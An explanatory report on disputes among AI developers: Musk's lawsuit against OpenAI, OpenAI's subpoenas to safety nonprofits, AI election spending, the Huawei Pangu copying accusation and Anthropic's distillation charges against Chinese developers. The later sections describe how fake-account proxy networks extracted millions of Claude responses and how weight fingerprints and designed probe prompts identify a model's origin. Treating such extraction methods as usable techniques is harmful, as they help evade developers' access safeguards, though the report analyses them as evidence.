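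Many people repeated the private allegations, which made them look better supported than they were. Farrow took nearly a dozen calls about them from government officials, investment firms and rivals, and he heard prominent executives repeat them at conferences as common knowledge. None of this counts as corroboration if everyone was passing on the same rumour. The number of people who complained about Altman's honesty is better evidence, because many of them were describing their own experience.

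Farrow thinks the dossiers hurt the better-founded criticism by obscuring it. This seems plausible, because a reader who learns that Musk's associates have been pushing false stories about Altman has a reason to discount every story about Altman, including ones Musk had nothing to do with. The campaign may therefore have helped OpenAI.

### OpenAI's letter to the attorneys general

OpenAI used the article the day it appeared. Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, wrote to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon listed Musk's attempts to gain control of OpenAI, from a proposed merger with his car company, Tesla, to the takeover bid. He accused Musk of directing the spread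 of false allegations in the press and of colluding with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Russell reported in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond.

The letter was itself an accusation by a competitor, and OpenAI stood to gain from a state investigation of Musk just before a trial in which he wanted its chief executive removed. OpenAI had already used the lawsuit to subpoena nonprofits that criticised it. Kwon also relied selectively on The New Yorker, using its findings about Musk's investigators although the same article contained the most detailed public case yet against Altman. But OpenAI made the complaint openly, and it could cite reporters who had no reason to favour it for its claims about the dossiers. The attorneys general also had the power to find out who had paid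 for what. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter, but neither attorney general appears to have announced any action since.

### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, counted roughly from when he knew or should have known about the alleged harm. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for helping OpenAI. She said the evidence for the finding was substantial enough that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

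The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or enriched themselves improperly, so OpenAI can't treat the verdict as a finding of innocence. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes a post in which Musk said, correctly, that the court had not ruled on the merits, and dismissed its reason as "a calendar technicality". He was wrong to add that there was "no question" the two men had stolen a charity, because the jury had not decided that.

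OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk sued five years later, after he had started a competitor. This timing fits OpenAI's account of his motive better than his own, although he could reply that he did not understand the full situation until the board fired Altman.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). He faces an uphill task, because the timing of his claim was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on those. No ruling on the appeal seems to have followed by early December 2026. (xAI is separately appealing the dismissal of its trade secret suit against OpenAI, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes.)

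### What the lawsuit made public

Jeremy Kahn of Fortune had long assumed that for Musk "the lawsuit itself was the whole point", whether or not he won. If Musk mainly wanted to embarrass OpenAI, he succeeded. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not consider the case groundless. She sent it to trial despite OpenAI's repeated attempts to have it thrown out, partly because the outcome depended on which witnesses a jury believed.

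The lawsuit produced evidence that no journalist could have compelled. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati and others. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which was relevant to the claim of unjust enrichment. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about their concerns over Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

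Some of this was already public. The Wall Street Journal had described Altman's firing in detail in March 2025, Toner had said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied, and OpenAI had published some of the founders' emails. The biggest addition was Sutskever's account of how he compiled his memo. Musk's lawyer got him to confirm the memo's existence, purpose and most damaging sentence. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then got him to admit how little of it he had verified. The public learned both the accusation and its weaknesses because each side had hired a lawyer to look for them, which doesn't happen when a company secretly gives a dossier to a reporter.

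Under questioning by Eddy, Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after Altman's firing, OpenAI's board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the company's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, and said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. Asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director that month, he said he had heard only speculation. His testimony shows that Anthropic stood to gain from Altman's removal, but gives no good reason to think Anthropic helped cause it.

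The trial was a poor source of information about OpenAI's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, and the lawyers asked about safety practices mostly when they were relevant to Altman's honesty or the charity's purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's side argued in closing that OpenAI had failed to prioritise safety as its founding charter required. The jury did not have to consider that argument. The most specific evidence of a broken safety promise, the missing computing power, came from researchers who had talked to The New Yorker.

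## Claims that AI safety critics work for a rival

Companies sometimes attack a rival through proxies, as Oracle and Facebook both did, so a developer that suspects its critics of secretly working for a competitor may be right. The suspicion is also convenient for the developer, because it shifts the argument from what the critics said to who pays them. In 2025 OpenAI acted on such a suspicion by serving subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on at least seven nonprofits.

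### OpenAI's subpoenas

The demands grew out of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called Musk's offer for the company a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt it, and asked the court to stop further attacks. This gave OpenAI a legal basis for asking outsiders about Musk's activities. It also asked about Meta because Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing the offer, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025).

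*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names the recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas. Encode had three full-time staff and had worked on SB 53. The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and was behind The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's move away from its nonprofit roots. The others were the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the campaign group Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). All of them had criticized OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI also served personal subpoenas on Johnston, on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and on the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark.

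Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces them. Several concerned whether Musk had helped to found Encode, given it money or coordinated with it. In others, OpenAI went much further, asking for the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts, and everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance. It also wanted "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". It reportedly sought the same from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

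In August, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with his subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin kept the details private until Newsom had signed the bill, then accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

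### The case for and against the subpoenas

Kwon's explanation was that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission advising the court from someone who is not a party to the case. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, replied that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for doing this, and that Encode's brief already contained funding information. They could both be right about the funding, since a group can say who paid for a brief without listing all its funders. Page was not neutral, as he had worked with several of the recipients on an open letter against the restructuring. But he also made the easily checked point that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal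 Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in the Musk case. Kwon said that groups like these had campaigned against the restructuring, as Musk had, and that this raised the same questions about money and coordination.

Kwon also defended the breadth of the requests, writing that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. That is how litigation usually works, but it doesn't explain why the requests covered SB 53. Encode's conversations with legislators had no obvious bearing on Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI had its own reasons to be curious about them. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Kwon called this harmonisation and denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. Calvin thought the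 proposal could have exempted OpenAI from the most important requirements.

The recipients denied any connection with Musk. Calvin said that he "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him". Johnston said that if asked about Musk's money, he would happily have answered "man I wish", and pointed out that The Midas Project's public tax filing showed income below $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. By contrast, Musk publicly gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which may be why OpenAI named the institute alongside Musk and Meta in its questions to Encode. But the gift came eight years before Musk founded xAI, so it is weak evidence that the institute was helping him compete in 2025.

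Answering a subpoena is expensive even for a group with nothing to hide. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told Field. Full compliance would also have exposed former OpenAI employees, because The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with them and The Midas Project would have had to give OpenAI its records of those conversations.

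Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected in public, though he thought it might put his career at risk. "This doesn't seem great", he wrote. Achiam agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him on the public record without becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The journalist Timothy Lee, whom thezvi quotes, suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That might explain the original requests, but it fits less well with Kwon's response, since he could have blamed the lawyers and instead called the subpoenas a routine step.

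### What the court allowed and what OpenAI learned

The court was uneasy about OpenAI's requests before the nonprofits went public. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery and potential discovery". Late that month, a magistrate judge ruled that further requests about the offer and any role Meta had in it would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling dealt with the takeover offer and did not settle whether OpenAI could ask a nonprofit to name its donors or hand over its correspondence about a bill.

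OpenAI seems not to have pursued the matter. Encode formally objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. By October the period for gathering evidence had closed, and Kwon acknowledged that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

The subpoenas therefore produced no public evidence that Musk had funded or directed any of these groups. This doesn't prove that no link existed, since the recipients refused some of the requests, but OpenAI had strong reason to publish evidence of a link if it had any. On a web page created in 2026 to document Musk's conduct, OpenAI accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but it names none of the seven nonprofits. The intermediaries that The New Yorker's reporters came across had spread stories about Altman's private life, which has little in common with filing a brief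 or supporting a bill.

### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI had better grounds for questioning CANI than for questioning Encode. Encode was founded in 2020 and had a record of work on AI policy, whereas CANI was new, had not disclosed its donors, and supported a California bill that could have hindered the restructuring of one particular company. OpenAI wrote to request a meeting with CANI's president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, and to ask who funded the group, which had incorporated too recently for its funding sources to appear in a tax filing. According to Techreport, CANI replied that it was a "grassroots" organisation with various funders, including relatives of Suchir Balaji, and that Musk was not among them.

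OpenAI then complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. Its lawyer, Ann O'Leary, alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. She said the group's backers might hold stakes in OpenAI's competitors worth billions of dollars.

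The evidence linking CANI to Musk was weak. OpenAI's lawyer noted that the coalition's arguments resembled those Musk was making in court, but so did those of many other opponents of the restructuring. OpenAI also noticed that the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street's former name and who said, "Elon doesn't know anything about it."

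OpenAI could reasonably ask who was paying for a lobbying campaign aimed at it, but it had no good evidence that Musk was. If Balaji's relatives were important donors, CANI had backers with a strong grievance against OpenAI and no commercial interest in a competitor. Legislators might well have wanted to know about those backers, but their support would not have made CANI a front for a rival.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

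In October 2025, the same month as Calvin's posts, David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about why people should be afraid of what AI systems are becoming. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks meant that Anthropic's safety warnings were themselves a way of competing, not that a hidden sponsor was behind them.

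Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its stricter duties, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

This answer is convincing about start-ups, because anyone can read the exemption in the law, but less so about Anthropic's larger competitors, which have to comply. A company that already does most of what a law requires benefits when its rivals have to catch up, even if it also believes in the law. Sacks's claim about responsibility looks exaggerated, at least for California. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, late in the bill's passage, after Encode and others had been working on it for months. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking Encode whether Musk had been involved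 in its work on the same bill. Sacks and OpenAI had linked support for one bill to two different competitors, and neither produced evidence that a competitor had started it.

### The money on both sides

Four months after Sacks's post, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The group has links to three political action committees, one supporting Republicans, one Democrats and one both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* put its total at more than $80 million in June. The group had received only the first of Anthropic's gifts by then, so at least three-quarters of the money had come from other donors.

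Anthropic stipulated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. This limits the group, but probably less than it appears to. If a group was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, a gift reserved for education frees the same amount for elections. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

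The opposing network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The Brockmans are separate from OpenAI, but their large stake in it gives them much the same interest in how governments regulate the company.

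The two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them by early July, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). By the November 2026 elections, AI super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates) had spent only $79 million on candidates for 68 House and Senate seats.

More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million,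 for a Republican in South Carolina who lost. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on competitive races backed losers. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What a funding link can prove

These sums make it reasonable to ask whether an AI policy group has a developer behind it. What the funding reveals about the group's motives depends on what the money was for. A payment for a particular advertisement, like Microsoft's to the Independent Institute, is strong evidence that the sponsor wanted that message published. A general grant is weaker evidence, as Facebook's document on Soros showed. Agreement without any money is weaker still, and nobody inferred that Delaware's attorney general worked for Musk when she also filed an amicus brief in his case.

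Donors also look for groups that already agree with them, so a group's opinion may be the reason for a gift rather than the result of it. The order of events helps distinguish the two. Encode began three years before xAI existed, so Musk can't have set it up to help xAI, though he could in principle have paid it later. A group that changed its position soon after a large gift would deserve more suspicion than one that had argued the same thing for years.

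A group's funding is most useful for understanding what it chooses to investigate. An organisation that depends on Anthropic could publish only accurate criticism of OpenAI and still mislead readers by never examining Anthropic as closely. Readers can check whether the group holds its donor to the same standard on the same question. The test also works for groups with donors on the other side. Leading the Future's backers disliked a law Bores had written, which helps explain why the group singled him out but doesn't show whether the law was good.

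A funding link can't show that a claim is false. If Musk had secretly paid for Encode's brief, the public would have had the same interest in OpenAI's restructuring, and the twelve former OpenAI employees who supported Musk's suit would still have known how the company had recruited them. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaking its safety framework, readers could check the charge against the published wording, regardless of who paid Johnston's salary. Funding matters more when readers have to take a group's word for something. For example, nobody outside could check whether Johnston had fairly reported the confidential interviews behind The OpenAI Files.

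Sacks's argument has the same limits. If Anthropic did support SB 53 partly to burden its competitors, legislators would have a reason to check whether the law's thresholds suited Anthropic, but they would learn nothing about whether AI models can cause catastrophes. The argument also applies to Sacks, who had made his career investing in the kind of start-ups he said he was defending.

### When critics should have to name their donors

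American courts have treated donor lists as sensitive since the civil rights era, when Alabama tried to obtain the membership list of the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court that heard Musk's case, protected a political campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit. It held that anyone seeking such material must show that it is highly relevant, keep the request narrow and be unable to get the information elsewhere. OpenAI's question about Musk's donations to Encode was narrow, but OpenAI could have asked Musk, who was a party to the case. Its demands for every donor and every document about SB 53 look very hard to justify by that standard.

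Who receives the information matters a good deal. A regulator that learns who a group's donors are can check them against lobbying rules and keep the rest confidential, but a company can use the same information to work out which foundations to approach and which former employees have been talking. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests were likely to be "chilling" for this reason, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs. OpenAI's complaint about CANI was better in this respect, because it asked a public body to investigate a group that was lobbying for a specific bill.

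OpenAI could also have asked each group only whether a competing developer, or anyone with a large stake in one, had funded it or helped plan its campaign. The group could have answered in a sworn statement, and a judge could have inspected the records privately if there were grounds to doubt it. That would have covered everything Kwon said he wanted to know without exposing ordinary donors or confidential sources.

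Demands for disclosure are easier to justify when they target groups that spend heavily on elections, but the current rules leave large gaps. Super PACs have to name their donors, but they can be less open about their spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a watchdog's complaint from May 2026 about two affiliates of Leading the Future. The complaint said that they had sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations whose official addresses were mail centres, and that this hid the firms that did the work. Public First Action does not have to identify its donors at all because of its legal form, as CIO Insider notes. The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it.

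## Accusations of copied AI models: Huawei's Pangu and the claims against Chinese developers

Outsiders can check a claim that one AI developer copied another's model only if they have access to the evidence. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of building a model on top of one from its competitor Alibaba. The group based its accusation on a calculation that anyone could repeat, because both companies had published their models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of training on answers from their models, but most of the evidence was in the accusers' own server records.

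### The fingerprint in Huawei's model

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The release included the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning it had enlarged the existing model and trained it further instead of starting from scratch.

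A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has four large tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O, that help it relate words to each other. For each table, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gave four sequences per model, one for each type of table, with one value per layer. They rescaled the sequences so that only their shapes mattered, then calculated the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 that they had no such relationship.

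The correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models the group compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also tested the method on models with a known origin, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one. In that model, the pattern was still present after the conversion.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that HonestAGI had also cited a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's published code. Huawei answered that it had used some open-source code and labelled it properly. The notice is weak evidence either way, because a company can reuse a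 competitor's code without reusing its weights. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-14B allowed reuse of both, so the damaging part of the accusation was that Huawei had lied about where its model came from.

### How strong the evidence was

The fingerprint reduces a table of millions of weights to a single number, so each comparison rests on a few dozen points. These numbers also tend to change gradually from one layer to the next, which makes a chance resemblance much more likely than it would be between random sequences. HonestAGI compared too few models to show how often that happens. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. The paper carelessly gives the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in one passage and 15 trillion in another. HonestAGI also speculated that Huawei's engineers were "probably aware of their misconduct", which no statistic about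 weights could show.

HonestAGI's method performed better in later research than these objections suggest. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, reported that it correctly identified whether two models were related 99.6% of the time on a standard set of test cases. They had no reason to exaggerate its accuracy, since they were promoting a competing method that scored 100%. But they noted that HonestAGI's method gives only a similarity score, so someone still has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Their own method tries to align the two models' internal representations of the same words, then calculates the probability that so close a match would arise by chance. This works even when the models divide text into tokens differently, as Pangu and Qwen do.

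A self-described employee of Noah's Ark Lab then supported the accusation in a long account, which a Chinese forum had reposted by 6 July. To prove that the account was genuine, hw-whistleblower (2025) named the lab's managers in *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu") and described working Saturdays in Suzhou, where the staff once got crayfish with their afternoon tea. These details suggest that the writer knew the lab, but they aren't evidence of how it made a particular model. An insider could have provided much better evidence, such as training logs or copies of the model saved early in its training. Those copies would show whether it had started from random numbers or from Qwen.

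Huawei could have shown the same records to an outside examiner but does not seem to have done so. No court or neutral body appears to have ruled on the dispute, so the striking similarity still has no settled explanation, despite Huawei's specific denial. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

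There is no sign that Alibaba took any part in the accusation. HonestAGI stated that it had no outside funding and no competing interests. That assurance is worth little from people whose identities nobody has confirmed, but the calculation doesn't depend on it. Alibaba did stand to gain some prestige if Huawei had needed its model. So did other companies, because Huawei was using Pangu to show that its Ascend chips could replace those of the American chipmaker Nvidia. (Even an upcycled Pangu would have needed a great deal of further training on those chips.)

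### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

OpenAI had complained about the practice since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee on China that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic made the most detailed charges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic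 does not sell access to Claude in China.

On 10 June Anthropic alleged in a letter to two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the charges to seven Chinese developers.

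| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
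| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The September figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. If both Alibaba counts are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, so the traffic grew sharply in the weeks after Anthropic wrote to the senators. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later connected more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

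### How Anthropic identified the companies

The developers mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access using networks of fake accounts. Anthropic looked for accounts that sent huge numbers of similar requests, shared payment methods or showed coordinated activity. It then linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour.

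Some of the links Anthropic described are quite specific. It said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

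In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and alleged that Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions but published no error rate. Mistakes are possible because the proxy networks mix customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and combined distillation with unrelated requests, and some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released totals and descriptions, not the logs. In its September report, Anthropic listed domain names and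 an internet address that other companies could use to search their own records for a network of fake dating apps, but it gave no such list for the distillation campaigns.

### Replies from China and action in Washington

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the charges. In September, China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry was both denying the conduct and excusing it. The excuse has some force against the word "attack", because distillation itself is ordinary and, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes, not illegal. It does not answer the allegations about fake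 accounts and stolen payment cards.

The US government adopted the companies' charges within months. On 23 April, a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, the White House accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six named companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

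The agencies probably did more than repeat Anthropic's list. They named StepFun, which Anthropic had not, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They also said which American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This makes the general charge more credible, although the United States is competing with China over AI and is hardly neutral.

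Penalties have been harder to find. According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, the administration considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had blacklisted no Chinese developer for distillation by mid-October. It does not seem to have done so by early December either. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule would hinder both distillation and ordinary training, and it is hard to say how much the accusations contributed to it.

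Some evidence has come from outside the accusing companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. In late November, a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If true, this implies that Z.ai was relying on distillation. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and neither report is enough to confirm Anthropic's counts.

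### What the accusers could gain

Chinese developers sell capable models cheaply, so Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if customers see those models as copies. Anthropic also argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that relayed requests had exposed private data belonging to Chinese developers' customers. Both claims may be correct, and both give businesses a reason to avoid Chinese suppliers.

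The policy gains could be larger. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which raise its Chinese rivals' costs. Critics cite China's rapid progress as proof that the limits don't work. Anthropic replied in February that this progress depended in significant part on distillation, which itself requires large numbers of advanced chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July the company was citing distillation in a call for tighter controls. How much distillation contributed therefore matters to the argument, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure it, since a company could collect millions of answers and learn little from them.

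The charges also reflected badly on Anthropic, because they revealed that its defences had let through well over 100 million exchanges from a single competitor. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well an American developer could defend its lead, an awkward question for a company preparing to sell shares. A company inventing a scandal would probably have chosen one that made its product look harder to copy.

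### What a neutral examiner would need

A test like HonestAGI's would not settle the distillation charges, even though Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published model weights. It detects whether one model was built from another's weights, but a distilled model can start from its own random weights and learn only from the other model's answers. Zhang and Goldstein count two models that start from separate random weights as unrelated, however much training data they share. Anthropic also keeps Claude's weights secret, so outsiders could not make the comparison.

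Outsiders can sometimes test a closed model by questioning it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a set of designed prompts that identified models derived from five known base models, with almost no false alarms among about 700 suspect models. But this method, too, tests for a shared origin. Similar answers alone prove little, because models with different origins often answer open-ended questions in nearly the same way. Claude's answers are also widely available online, where any developer might collect them without a fake account.

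An examiner would have to establish separately that the accounts were fraudulent, that a particular company controlled them, and that it trained a model on what they collected. For the first two, Anthropic would have to provide the original logs, including times, internet addresses and payment records, and some assurance that nobody had altered them. The examiner would also need to test the attribution method on accounts whose owners were already known, to see how often it identified the wrong company. Cloud providers, payment firms and other AI developers could supply records that Anthropic does not control. The examiner could do all this confidentially, because the logs contain customers' conversations and would reveal how Anthropic detects abuse.

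The charge that Moonshot relayed its customers' requests is easier to check, because those customers may have kept the answers. If an answer a customer received from Moonshot's Kimi model matches word for word an answer in Anthropic's logs from the same moment, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

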